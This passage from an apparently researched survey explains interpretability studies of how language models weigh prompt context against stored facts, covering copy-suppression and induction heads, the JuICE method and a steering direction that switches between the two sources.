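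Accuracy changed little in these tests, which suggests the edit did not simply disrupt the models' reasoning. On a harder set of maths problems, however, changing a short opening to "Okay" raised Llama-8B's accuracy from 53.4% to 66.8%. The effect on length was weaker in programming, where changing a long opening to a short one shortened the remaining reasoning by 5 to 13%.

At every position, Liu and colleagues then calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's predictions after "First" and after "Okay", with the rest of the text identical. The 10% of positions with the highest values accounted for 69 to 82% of the total. These positions were more common early in the text but also appeared much later.

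This is probably because recent text usually leaves few plausible continuations. After "17 − 5 =", the model will write "12" whatever its first word was. The first word can matter more where several continuations are plausible, such as after a result, when the model could either finish or write "Wait" and check its work. On a problem about the age of someone's sister, Qwen-7B's reasoning took 125 tokens when it began with "First" and 1,030 when it began with "Okay", because in the longer version the model kept checking an answer it had already found. Both versions gave the right age, 28.

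To test whether the sensitive positions contribute to the difference in length, the researchers blocked attention from those positions to the first word. On the two sets of maths problems, this reduced the length gap between "First" and "Okay" by 51 to 96%. Blocking every third position reduced it less, even though it affected more positions. In the example about the sister, blocking attention at 20 positions shortened the "Okay" reasoning from 1,030 tokens to 168. On programming problems, however, blocking every third position reduced the gap more for two of the three models.

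The remaining gap could have several causes. One is that the internal vectors at the intervening positions also depend on the first word, even when the words there are identical. Later positions can still attend to those vectors when they can't attend to the first word directly.

### How written words pass the influence on

The first word may act partly through the 199 fixed words that follow it. Its direct effect, with those words held constant, is clearly large, but the words matter too. When the researchers kept only the first 50 tokens of Qwen-1.5B's long reasoning, changing the opening to "To" shortened the remainder by 83%. When they kept 200 tokens, the same change shortened it by 71%. The additional text, written after the original opening, apparently kept the reasoning closer to its original length.

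In another experiment, Liu and colleagues kept the first word but, at the sensitive positions, sampled the next token from the model's predictions for the other opening. Reasoning that began with "First" became 3.7 to 7.9 times as long with predictions for "Okay", and reasoning that began with "Okay" became 53 to 90% shorter with predictions for "First". They replaced the predictions at no more than 24% of positions, and in one case at less than 1%.

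A short minimal context doesn't rule out an early cause, because each sampled word stays in the text and affects what follows. If opening with "Okay" makes the model more likely to write "Wait" 300 tokens later, the tokens after "Wait" may still be predictable from recent text alone. Their minimal context length would then be short, even though the passage might not exist without "Okay".

All three models learned their reasoning from the same larger model, DeepSeek-R1, so other model families may respond differently. The interventions also changed the sensitive positions as a group, and it is unclear which positions matter most.

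### Why averages hide these cases

Vakilian and colleagues also found that, by their measure, short contexts were sufficient slightly more often in text written by a reasoning model than in other texts. This is compatible with a strong effect of the first word. For example, if a hypothetical model could stop once every 100 tokens, with a 10% chance each time after opening with "Okay" and a 50% chance after "First", its reasoning would average 1,000 tokens after "Okay" and 200 after "First". The Jensen–Shannon divergence between its predictions after the two openings would be 0.10 nats at each possible stopping point, but only 0.001 nats averaged over all positions.

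In ordinary text, too, long contexts improve predictions of some tokens more than others. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, found that average predictions on web pages and Wikipedia kept improving up to about 10,000 characters of context, or roughly 2,000 tokens. About half of the fall in the models' uncertainty came from a growing group of tokens that they could predict almost perfectly. The rest came from gradual improvement on the other tokens.

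Average perplexity can also mislead people who compare models. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025), several teams found that average perplexity on long texts did not track how well models understood them. Perplexity did track understanding when researchers counted only the tokens that depend on context. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) selects such tokens by two criteria. The actual token must be more than 7.4 times as likely given the full text as given only a nearby chunk (a gain of 2 nats), and its probability given the full text must be above 13.5%.

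This selection matters because an average over a long text can hide a large effect on a few tokens. Suppose the first line of a 5,000-token article names London as the capital of France, and the article relies on this claim twice near the end. If the first line raises the probability of "London" from 0.0002 to 0.6 in both places, each prediction improves by 8 nats, but the average over the article improves by only 0.003 nats. The selection rule would pick out both tokens.

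It would still miss the more harmful case, in which "Paris" appears later in the article but the first line makes the model predict "London". The longer context makes "Paris" less likely, so the token fails the first condition. Finding these cases requires comparing the model's predictions with and without the false statement at every position, whichever word comes next.

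## Attention heads that copy and heads that suppress copying

Suppose a prompt reads "The iPhone was developed by Google. The iPhone was developed by". Only attention heads can carry "Google" to the last position, where the model predicts the next word. Researchers have found several heads that do this and a few that lower the false answer's logit.

### How a head copies

An induction head copies whatever followed the current words the last time they appeared. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines these heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current one the first time, and it must raise that token's logit.

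Copying takes two heads in different layers. With the prompt "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", they work as follows:

1. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token to the position after it. The vector at "Google" now also records that "by" came before.
2. At the final "by", the induction head searches for positions that follow an earlier "by", and finds "Google".
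3. It copies "Google" to the last position, which raises the word's logit.

None of these steps depends on any fact about phones or companies.

When Olsson and colleagues removed induction heads from small models, the models lost much of their ability to use earlier text. For large models, their evidence was mostly correlational. Induction heads form at the point in training when models suddenly become better at using earlier text. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) identified induction heads in a model with 66 billion parameters. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that the attention pattern is a better way to recognise induction heads than the ability to copy, because nearly all heads can copy to some extent.

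Strict induction needs a literal repetition. If the prompt ends with "Q: What is the capital of France? A:", the last tokens have not occurred before, so there is nothing to match. Olsson and colleagues hypothesize that heads in larger models also match text that is merely similar.

### How a stored fact reaches the last position

The stored answer takes a different route. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced it in GPT-J and a 48-layer version of GPT-2. They tested each model on about 1,200 sentences that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" (Apple). They blocked the last position from attending to particular words, in a few neighbouring layers at a time.

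Blocking attention to the subject, "Beats Music", lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%, with the largest effect in the middle and upper layers. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35 to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. Agarwal found the same order for capitals, where the last position represented the kind of fact before the particular answer.

Early feed-forward layers add many related facts at the subject's position. At the last token of "Iron Man", for example, the logit lens shows words such as "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". In the upper layers, nearly half of the 50 top-ranked words at such positions also occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Attention heads then extract the answer from the subject's position. Geva and colleagues observed this extraction in about 70% of predictions.

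*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) divides the extracting heads by what they attend to. Subject heads attend to the subject and extract its attributes, including ones irrelevant to the question. Relation heads attend to the words that name the relation and extract many possible answers. Mixed heads do both. The contributions of these heads add up at the last position. In the France prompt, relation heads would presumably raise the logits of both London and Paris, since both are capitals.

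### Two heads that favour the fact

Ortu and colleagues tested whether models copy an answer from the context or recall a fact from training, using 10,000 prompts like the one about the iPhone. GPT-2 small favoured the context answer in 96% of them and Pythia-6.9B in about 70%.

To see which heads were responsible, the researchers multiplied each head's output at the last position by the unembedding matrix. The result is the amount that the head adds directly to each token's logit. They scored each head by

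contribution = logit added to the context answer − logit added to the true answer

Four heads in layers 9 and 10 had large positive scores. Two others, L10H7 (head 7 in layer 10, counting from 0) and L11H10, had large negative scores and together accounted for about 70% of the negative contributions in the network.

L10H7 and L11H10 favoured "Apple", but they attended mainly to "Google", as the copying heads did, and not to "iPhone", from which one would expect them to extract the developer. They favoured the true word by lowering the logit of the false one, by 1.13 and 1.05 on average, more than any other head did. They added less to the logit of the true word than the average head in their layers.

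Ablating both heads cut the share of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. Ortu and colleagues then strengthened the heads by multiplying one attention weight in each, from the last position to the false word. The best of the four factors they tried, 5, raised the share of true answers to about 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, the same change to three heads raised the share from 30% to about 50%.

The ablation better shows the heads' normal effect, which is to preserve about 350 true answers in 10,000. The larger effect comes from pushing the heads outside their normal range. A head's attention weights are scaled to add up to 1, but the researchers multiplied the chosen weight after this scaling, so a weight of 0.6 on "Google" would become 3.

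### Copy suppression in ordinary text

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) had already studied L10H7 on ordinary web text in *Copy Suppression*. They found that the head mainly responds when earlier components predict a word that has already appeared. It attends to that earlier occurrence and lowers the word's logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again, and the head lowers the logit for "love", which makes "war" more likely.

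The head's weights fit this description. For 96% of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, the weights match a prediction of the token to that same token more strongly than to any other. For 85%, the token is among the ten whose logits the head lowers most when it attends to that token. When the researchers removed everything the head does except these two behaviours, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained. They did not explain when the head acts strongly or weakly.

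Copy suppression explains why L10H7 attends to "Google". Copying heads in earlier layers have already raised the word's logit, and L10H7 responds to that prediction. This process does not require the model to detect that the statement is false.

Copy suppression also makes ablation results harder to interpret. If researchers remove a copying head, the suppressing heads have less to suppress, so part of the lost effect returns. In sentences like those about John and Mary, L10H7 and L11H10 accounted for 39% of this self-repair. The two heads can also replace each other. Without L10H7, the copied word remains a strong prediction, so L11H10 suppresses it more. Ortu and colleagues avoided this second problem by ablating both heads together.

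### False statements or all copying

Ortu and colleagues treat the two heads as part of a mechanism for factual recall, which could mean that the heads make "Google" less likely because it is the wrong answer. But if they suppress copying in general, they should also make a true word less likely when the model is about to repeat it.

Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies*, tested this with true statements, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by", and strengthened the same heads' attention to the stated word. GPT-2's share of correct answers fell below 90% with a factor of 5 and below 70% with a factor of 10. Pythia-6.9B's share also fell below 70% with a factor of 10, and its wrong answers were mostly "the" or "also".

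This is good evidence for general copy suppression. Multiplying an attention weight does little if the weight is near zero, so the heads must already have attended to the true word. Large factors can disrupt any model, but strengthening random heads in the same layers of GPT-2 by a factor of up to 10 mostly left the answers to the original prompts unchanged. McDougall and colleagues also tested repeated random tokens, where no continuation is true or false, and found that L10H7 opposed copying more strongly than any other head in GPT-2 small.

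The heads might still suppress false words somewhat more than true ones. The test with true statements used strengthened heads, so it does not show how selective the heads are at normal strength.

Campregher and colleagues also found that 62% of the GPT-2 prompts did not require recall, because the subject's name contained the true answer, as "Microsoft Office 2007" contains "Microsoft". With a factor of 10, GPT-2 gave the true answer in 71% of these prompts but in only 23% of the others. In 45% of the others, it gave neither the true answer nor the false one.

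When GPT-2 no longer copies the false word, it can often copy the true one from the subject's name, so much of its apparent recovery of facts may also be copying. Pythia-6.9B depended less on hints in the subject's name, which appeared in only 29% of its prompts. In the prompts without them, strengthening the heads raised its share of true answers from about 30% to 40%.

The wording of the two sentences also mattered. The table shows how often GPT-2 gave the true answer when Campregher and colleagues changed one or both.

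| False statement | Sentence to complete | Normal attention | Attention × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "iPhone was developed by Google." | "iPhone was developed by" | 4.1% | 50.3% |
| "Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google." | "iPhone was developed by" | 21.9% | 76.5% |
| "iPhone was developed by Google." | "Consider iPhone. It was developed by" | 6.0% | 61.8% |
| "Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google." | "Consider iPhone. It was developed by" | 0.5% | 29.0% |

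Exact repetition produced more answers from the context than a change of form did, as one would expect from induction. The longer repeated pattern produced even fewer true answers than the original prompt.

### A corrected dataset and a newer model

In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) found an error in Ortu and colleagues' data. Ortu and colleagues had meant to keep only prompts whose facts the model could recall without the false statement, but GPT-2 small ranked the true answer first for only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts, and Pythia-6.9B for 9,137. So in nearly half of the GPT-2 prompts, the false statement had no correct stored answer to override.

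The main result survived the correction. On 6,098 properly filtered prompts, GPT-2 gave the true answer 5% of the time. Strengthening the two heads raised this to 46% of the responses that matched either answer. (Dotsinski and colleagues call this intervention "ablation", although it makes the heads stronger.)

They also replaced the unfinished sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone? Answer:". On a somewhat different set of 4,329 prompts, GPT-2 now gave the true answer 50% of the time with its heads unchanged, and 64% of the time with the heads strengthened. The reported figure of 94% for the strengthened heads leaves out the third of prompts on which GPT-2 gave neither answer.

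A larger model, Qwen3-14B, showed the opposite pattern in the capitals test by Fouilhé and colleagues. It kept none of its stored capitals when the prompt ended with a question, but most of them when the prompt ended by repeating the start of the false statement. Literal induction should be strongest with exact repetition, so it can't be the main cause of the override in that model.

Changing the first word from "Redefine:" to "Review:" lowered GPT-2's share of true answers from 5% to 2%, while changing it to "Assess:" raised the share to 6%. With the two heads strengthened, the share ranged from 31% with "Review:" to 50% with "Validate:".

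More than half of the prompts in the original GPT-2 data were about cars or computers, where a product's name often begins with its maker's. Strengthening the two heads gave the true answer a majority only in prompts about cars, computers and telecommunications. Ortu and colleagues found the true answer most strongly at the subject's position in GPT-2's early layers, but Dotsinski and colleagues saw no such signal in prompts about arts and entertainment. The names of films and celebrities rarely contain the answer, so the original signal may have come largely from product names.

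The effects of attention heads in Pythia-6.9B also varied with the kind of answer. Campregher and colleagues found that L24H5 favoured the context answer when the answer was a place and the true answer when it was a language. Its average contribution was close to zero, so a search over the whole dataset would miss this head.

In Llama 3.1 8B, Dotsinski and colleagues found only one head, L27H20, that contributed strongly to the context answer, while support for the true answer was spread over several heads. Switching off L27H20 or strengthening the two heads that contributed most to the true answer raised the share of true answers only from 15% to at most 22%. Either the choice between answers depends on more heads in this model, or the logit lens fails to identify the important ones.

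### A single head for world capitals

Yu and colleagues used similar methods on the false statements about capitals. In Pythia-1.4B, they selected a "memory head" in layer 15 that favoured the stored capital and an "in-context head" in layer 19 that favoured the stated one. They multiplied the values that each head copies by a constant, which they chose on 200 examples and then applied to the full set of prompts.

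Multiplying the memory head's values by −0.7 raised the share of context answers from 26% to 86% and cut stored answers from 43% to 4%. It also removed the effect of a country's frequency in the training text. Increasing stored answers was harder, and strengthening the memory head raised their share only to about 50%. Strengthening the in-context head raised context answers by 12 percentage points, and common cities remained hard to promote.

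A factor of −0.7 reverses the head's contribution instead of just switching it off. If the memory head normally extracts "Warsaw", reversing it would lower the logit for "Warsaw". If it normally suppresses "London", reversing it would turn it into a copying head. Both would produce more context answers, and Yu and colleagues selected the head using a difference between two logits, which does not distinguish them.

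The researchers also decomposed the head's weights, found mostly geographical words, and concluded that the head promotes geographical information. But this kind of decomposition does not determine the sign of each direction, so the words show what the head deals with but not whether it promotes or suppresses them.

These settings did not have the same effect on CounterFact, the mixed collection of facts that the iPhone prompts come from. There, the model gave fewer stored answers, fewer context answers, and more answers that matched neither.

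### Heads that change roles

In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong questioned the division of attention heads into memory heads and context heads. They ablated parts of Gemma-2B while it answered questions about capitals under three conditions: no conflicting context, one false sentence, and a coherent false paragraph.

Removing the attention or feed-forward block of almost any layer made the stored answer less likely when there was no conflict and more likely when the model was given the false paragraph. With the single sentence, the effect varied by layer. Only 6 attention blocks made the stored answer more likely in all three conditions when removed.

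Individual heads could also reverse their effect. The table lists the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the context answer after a single false sentence. By that measure, they would be memory heads.

| Head removed | Context answer, one sentence | Stored answer, one sentence | Context answer, paragraph | Stored answer, paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | −0.03 | +0.04 | −0.03 |
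| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | −0.04 | +0.08 | −0.04 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.08 | −0.17 | +0.09 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.13 | +0.07 |

When a paragraph of supporting detail replaced the single sentence, the last two heads acted as context heads, since removing them helped the stored answer. Fouilhé and colleagues describe this as a change of role when the conflict changes slightly. But replacing a sentence with a paragraph is a fairly large change, so the table doesn't show that the roles are unstable under trivial edits.

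A head can change its effect without changing its weights because its output depends on the output of earlier layers. The researchers call this a superposition of context and memory, meaning that the same head can contribute to both. L10H0 in GPT-2 small is a likely example. It was one of the heads that strongly favoured "Google" in the iPhone prompts, and it is also one of the two that Lv and colleagues found carrying a country's name to the last position in ordinary recall.

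The effects of removing individual heads did not add up either. With the false paragraph, the stored answer had a probability of 0.03. Removing the head with the largest individual effect raised it to 0.12, and removing the top three raised it to 0.24. Removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14, although removing any one of the ten alone had also raised it.

### Running the model twice

Li, Chen and Tong designed a method called JuICE ("Just Run Twice") to avoid these interactions. They scale each head up or down on four example prompts and keep only the heads whose effect is not harmful in any of the three conditions. From these, they select a few with the largest total effect, for example five to strengthen and five to weaken.

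The model then processes each new prompt twice. In the first run, the researchers save the selected heads' outputs without changing anything. In the second, they add a multiple of each saved output to the same head's new output, using a negative multiple for heads they want to weaken. Because the saved outputs come from the unchanged run, changes to earlier heads don't affect the corrections added to later ones.

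A two-layer model in the paper shows why this can matter. Its first head records which token came before each position, and its second head uses this information to copy from the context. The second head can also recall a fact from its weights. If researchers delete the first head, the second can no longer copy and recalls the fact instead. If they then delete the second head too, they lose that fact, which is the answer they wanted. Subtracting the second head's saved output instead removes its copying signal and leaves the new recall signal in place.

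The table gives average accuracy on six relations, including capitals, athletes' sports and book authors. The one-run version scales the same kind of heads without using saved outputs.

| Model | Method | No conflict | One false sentence | False paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | None | 78.1% | 11.3% | 0.2% |
| Gemma-2B | Instruction to use memory | 78.1% | 29.6% | 10.5% |
| Gemma-2B | One run | 76.7% | 59.4% | 52.7% |
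| Gemma-2B | Two runs | 79.1% | 75.3% | 73.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | None | 82.5% | 25.9% | 0.2% |
| Llama-2-7B | Instruction to use memory | 82.5% | 55.0% | 19.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | One run | 80.2% | 74.4% | 71.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | Two runs | 82.2% | 82.5% | 83.0% |

With JuICE's two runs, the false paragraph lowered Gemma-2B's score by only about 6 points and did not lower Llama-2-7B's, so the stored answers were evidently still available inside both models. JuICE selected its heads using only the capital-city relation, yet it also worked on the other five relations. This differs from the result for the memory head in Pythia-1.4B, perhaps because JuICE selects only heads that behave consistently.

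The method can also make the model favour the context. On five datasets where the right answer was the one in the prompt, it raised average accuracy from 45% to 66% in Gemma-2B and from 35% to 67% in Llama-2-7B. It requires an extra run for every prompt, and the researchers set its scaling factors on separate validation examples.

Pham and colleagues applied JuICE to the conflicts they had created within a model's weights. When they targeted individual heads, JuICE succeeded in 84% of cases in Qwen3-4B and 99% in OPT-2.7B. In these tests, no passage in the prompt contradicted the stored facts, so heads that work well with this method need not be specialised for resisting false context.

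### Which heads carry an override

Attention heads L10H7 and L11H10 in GPT-2 small have the best evidence for mediating context's effect. They respond to the false word, and ablating or strengthening them changes the answer. Two University of Amsterdam teams that shared an author reproduced the effect of strengthening them. However, these heads reduce the false statement's influence on the answer rather than produce it. The evidence also comes mainly from short prompts in which the unfinished sentence closely follows the false statement.

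The evidence for the heads that copy "Google" is less complete. Their outputs add directly to the logit for "Google", so they contribute to the override. But Ortu and colleagues' ablation and scaling tests targeted the suppressing heads, so they don't show how many answers would change without the copying heads. In Gemma-2B, ablation does identify individual heads that support the false paragraph's answer, but two of the clearest examples oppose the context answer when the context is a single sentence.

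Newer models may need interventions on many more heads. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (Zheng and Shi, October 2026) studied a related kind of copying in Llama-3.1-8B. The prompts began with a true fact about a different subject, as in "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". The first sentence makes "Tokyo" more likely, although the right answer is "Beijing".

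They used an optimisation procedure to find heads whose removal restored the right answer's lead, and ranked them by the result. They measured success by

recovery = logits regained by removing the heads / logits lost because of the first sentence

They calculated recovery only for prompts where the model favoured the right answer without the extra sentence and the sentence reduced that answer's lead by at least 0.5 logits. Removing the top 20 heads gave an average recovery of 0.21, removing 40 gave 0.72, and removing 80, about 8% of the model's 1,024 heads, gave 1.46. These results fit the small effects that Dotsinski and colleagues obtained with one or two heads in the same model.

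A recovery above 1 means that removing the heads raised the right answer's lead beyond its original level, so recovery can't be read as the share of the distracting effect that passes through them. Removing random heads did not help in this way, and removing the selected heads left the model almost as good at completing ordinary facts. Replacing the selected heads' outputs with their outputs on prompts without the extra sentence also helped, so the result does not depend on setting the outputs to zero.

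Many of the same heads mattered for different kinds of facts. Zheng and Shi repeated the search separately for 19 relations, such as capitals, colours and parts of objects. On average, 33 of the 80 heads selected in each search were also in the general set, compared with about 6 expected by chance. Heads that seldom appeared in the separate searches gave a recovery of only 0.08. Heads selected for one relation still worked best on that relation. Zheng and Shi also repeated the main experiments on Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

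These results make a shared group of copying heads plausible in models of this size. But the prompts never stated anything false about China, so the right answer competed with another country's capital. Zheng and Shi chose this design to separate copying from a conflict with memory. No one has tested whether the same 80 heads also carry the answer when the prompt says that Tokyo is the capital of China.

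## A single direction that switches between context and stored knowledge

Minder, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, searched three open models for a single quantity that controls whether the model relies on context or stored knowledge, and found a candidate in each. If the choice does depend on one quantity, changing it should be enough to make a model ignore its context. Removing dozens of attention heads is a less precise way to do this.

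### The same prompt with opposite instructions

Each prompt in their task contains a false context, a question, and an instruction either to use only the context or to ignore it. In one prompt, the context is that the capital of France is London, the question is what the capital is, and the instruction is to listen only to the context, so the right answer is "London". The other prompt is identical except that the instruction is to ignore the context, so the right answer is "Paris".

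The score counts a question only if the model gets both versions right:

pair accuracy = questions answered correctly under both instructions / all questions

A model that always repeats the context would get half of the prompts right but have a pair accuracy of zero.

Most of the tests used paragraphs written by a language model to argue for false answers about 23 kinds of facts. One describes Pasi Rautiainen, who is Finnish, as a citizen of Tunisia. The instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B reached a pair accuracy of 45% on such questions. Fine-tuning it on 2,048 examples raised this to 95%, and the researchers looked for the internal switch in the fine-tuned model.

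### Which layers respond to the instruction

Because the two prompts contain the same facts, patching between them can transfer either the effect of the instruction or the answer the model has chosen because of it. To tell these apart, Minder and colleagues looked at when each reaches the last position.

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so there are more than four billion combinations to patch. The researchers used a search whose cost grows only in proportion to the number of layers:

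1. Copy the attention outputs at the last position from one run into the other, starting with the first layer and adding layers until the answer from the first run becomes decodable somewhere in the network.
2. Drop layers from the start of this range for as long as the answer remains decodable.
3. If later layers suppress the answer again, patch those too.

Patching layers 12 to 16 (counting from 0) reversed the choice in both directions. Patching only layers 13 to 15 was enough to make the model follow the context despite the instruction to ignore it. After that patch, the probability of the context answer stayed low until after layer 24, so the patched layers seem to carry the instruction's effect before the model retrieves the answer.

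The researchers then ran the search on prompts that shared an instruction but had different answers. To transfer a stored answer, such as Rome instead of Paris, they had to patch layers 15 to 21 and layer 24. To transfer a context answer, they patched layers 15 to 25 and layer 30, although patching every layer from 24 onwards also worked. The ranges overlap at layers 15 and 16, but patching only those two did not transfer a stored answer.

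### Swapping one component

Minder and colleagues next asked whether a single direction in the residual stream could replace the patch of several layers. Let h be the state at the last position after layer 16, and u a vector of length 1. The dot product u·h measures how far h extends along u. The swap is

patched h = h − (u·h) u + (u·h_source) u

The first subtraction removes the component along u, and the last term adds the component from the run with the opposite instruction. Everything perpendicular to u stays the same. The researchers trained u on pairs of prompts so that the swap made the model give the other prompt's answer.

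To use the direction as a control, they removed the instruction from the prompt and inserted a constant instead of a value from another run:

patched h = h − (u·h) u + c u

With c set to 6 for the context answer and −6 for the stored answer, the fine-tuned model reached a pair accuracy of 83%, compared with 95% with written instructions.

### Results in three model families

The researchers repeated the search in Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B and found a separate direction for each. They applied each direction, without retraining it, to other versions of the same model. The table shows pair accuracy first with a written instruction, then with the direction and no instruction.

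| Version of the model | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct model, fine-tuned on the task | 95% → 83% | 92% → 74% | 84% → 48% |
| Instruct model, ten examples in the prompt | 92% → 83% | 36% → 81% | 85% → 74% |
| Instruct model, no examples | 45% → 73% | 11% → 72% | 44% → 60% |
| Base model, fine-tuned on the task | 83% → 20% | 97% → 40% | 78% → 8% |
| Base model, ten examples in the prompt | 25% → 88% | 23% → 92% | 3% → 76% |
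| Base model, no examples | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

The direction controlled the ordinary instruct models better than a written instruction did, even though those models had never been trained on this task. The zeros in the last row are probably due to the base models failing to follow the prompt format, since the same models did well with the direction when given ten examples.

The fine-tuned base models are harder to explain, because they followed written instructions well but the direction barely controlled them. Minder and colleagues suggest this is because these models' weights differ most from those of the model where they found the direction. The instruction's wording during fine-tuning could also matter. When Mistral's instruct model was fine-tuned with "Context weight: 0" or "Context weight: 1" instead of a sentence, it again reached 92% with instructions, but only 8% with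 the direction. Llama's equivalent model still reached 81% with the direction.

Performance was lower on questions that required more than copying. In one set, the model had to combine the false fact with another. For example, the context might state that London is the capital of France and that Tunis is in the same country as London, and the question would be which country Tunis is in. The fine-tuned Llama scored 92% with instructions and 77% with the direction. In arithmetic, the context might state that 5 = 9, and the question might be the value of (5 + 1) / 2, which is 3 from stored knowledge and 5 from the context. Llama scored 53% on these with instructions and 37% with the direction. Mistral's pair accuracy on arithmetic with the direction was zero in all three versions tested.

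### What the direction mediates

The researchers inserted the same constant, 6, for every question. It contains no information about whether the context answer is London or Tunisia, so later layers must still retrieve the answer. This is the best evidence that the direction is separate from the states that carry either answer.

In mediation analysis terms, the treatment in this experiment is the instruction, since both prompts contain the same false statement. The direction therefore mediates the instruction's effect on which source the model uses, and the experiment doesn't show how "London" gets from the statement to the answer.

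The value of u·h also changes with the instruction when the model isn't being steered. Across the 12 Llama versions, the gap between the average values of u·h under the two instructions correlated with pair accuracy at 0.91. The correlation was 0.87 in Mistral and 0.98 in Gemma. This makes it less likely that the direction works only through a pathway that is inactive without steering. But a model that can't follow the instructions would probably show a small gap along many directions, so the correlation doesn't show that this direction differs from the others.

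In the Llama versions, the steering values of −6 and 6 were also well outside the range of u·h in ordinary runs, which was roughly −3 to 2. Normal variation may therefore have a much smaller effect, as with the strengthened attention heads in GPT-2.

The prompts without an instruction still included a general message to answer "considering the provided context", so they were not entirely neutral. The direction had to overcome this message to produce stored answers, which makes its success in doing so more impressive.

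### Conflicts without an instruction

People rarely tell a model which source to trust when its context and stored knowledge conflict. The closest test of Minder and colleagues' method on such ordinary conflicts is in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (Lou, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which used the method as a baseline for its own. The test used NQ-Swap, a set of real questions with passages altered by the entity substitution that Longpre and colleagues introduced. The table shows the share of responses that contained only the stored answer or only the context answer, before and after steering towards that answer.

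| Model | Stored answer | Context answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.7% → 53.5% | 49.4% → 52.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.5% → 50.8% | 36.7% → 46.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 32.8% → 58.6% | 52.6% → 60.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.2% → 52.1% | 45.8% → 54.6% |

The method moved every model in the intended direction, but mostly by less than the original results suggest. Pair accuracy can't exceed the lower of the two steered rates, so it was at most about 52% in Llama and Mistral. In the original study, the ordinary instruct versions reached 73% and 72%. Scoring may explain part of the difference, because Lou and colleagues allowed long responses and gave no credit to those that mentioned both answers.

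Lou and colleagues' own direction is easier to calculate. They average the model's internal state over questions alone and over questions with a conflicting passage, then subtract the second average from the first. They add a multiple of the result to the state at the last position of a new prompt, after layer 10 in Llama. On the same questions, this raised Llama's share of stored answers to 56.8% and its share of context answers to 55.5%.

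A direction calculated this way may only reflect whether any text precedes the question. To test this, the researchers calculated a second direction using irrelevant passages instead of conflicting ones. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.88, where 1 means identical. On ParaConflict, the direction from irrelevant passages raised the share of stored answers from 16% to 74%, while the direction from conflicting passages raised it to 87%. Across four datasets, the gain from the irrelevant-passage direction was between about half and four-fifths as large as the gain from the other.

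Lou and colleagues conclude that their direction represents more than sensitivity to context, because the version derived from conflicting passages always worked better. Its advantage was larger when they steered towards the context answer. But much of the gain in stored answers seems to come from making the model behave as if the prompt contained no passage.

The direction from NQ-Swap transferred unevenly to other datasets. It raised the share of stored answers from 16% to 84% on ParaConflict but only from 36% to 39% on CounterFact, the collection that includes the iPhone facts. Steering towards stored answers also lowered accuracy from 100% to between 81% and 98% when no conflicting passage was present. If the direction controlled only the preference for stored knowledge, accuracy should not have fallen. Lou and colleagues describe the direction as a useful control and not a complete mechanism.

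The studies also disagree on whether it is easier to push a model toward the context or toward its stored knowledge. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) found that copying from the context was easier to induce than recall. But when Lou and colleagues tested Minder and colleagues' method on Llama, steering added 20 points to stored answers and only 3 to context answers.

Very different interventions can produce similar results. On NQ-Swap, JuICE, which adjusts attention heads, raised Llama's share of stored answers to 53.4%. Minder and colleagues' direction raised it to 53.5%, and CK-PLUG, which changes the output probabilities, raised it to 54.5%. Because CK-PLUG works on the output, it doesn't need to affect the internal state that normally determines the choice between context and stored knowledge, so successful control is weak evidence that a method has found that state.

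### Whether unedited models use such a direction

Shih and colleagues tested this more directly, using their claims that something is "definitely" true or an "unverified rumour". Their prompts contained no instruction about which source to trust. They took only the claims that agreed with the model's stored answer, and calculated an authority direction by subtracting the model's average state after low-authority claims from its average state after high-authority ones.

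When they added four times this difference to the state in Qwen2.5-7B, after a single layer, the model followed low-authority false claims 76% of the time instead of 14%. They then limited themselves to values that occur naturally. For each false claim, they swapped the components along the authority direction between its high-authority and low-authority versions, at eight layers, and calculated

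gap closure = (rise in low-authority prompts + fall in high-authority prompts) / original gap

where the rise and fall are changes in how often the model follows the context. Gap closure was 68% in Qwen, 56% in Llama-3.1-8B and 30% in OLMo-2-7B, while random directions had almost no effect.

These figures add the effects of two swaps, so they would reach 200% if each swap fully reversed the effect of authority. On average, one swap transferred about 34% of the gap in Qwen, 28% in Llama and 15% in OLMo. The authority direction does mediate the effect of authority in these models, but most of that effect doesn't pass through it in a form the swap can transfer.

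On new facts in Qwen, swapping one direction per layer transferred 33% of the gap on average, and swapping four transferred 84%. But sets of four directions fitted to shuffled authority labels did as well or better in 66 of 99 trials. The extra directions can affect which source the model follows, but there is no good evidence that they represent authority.

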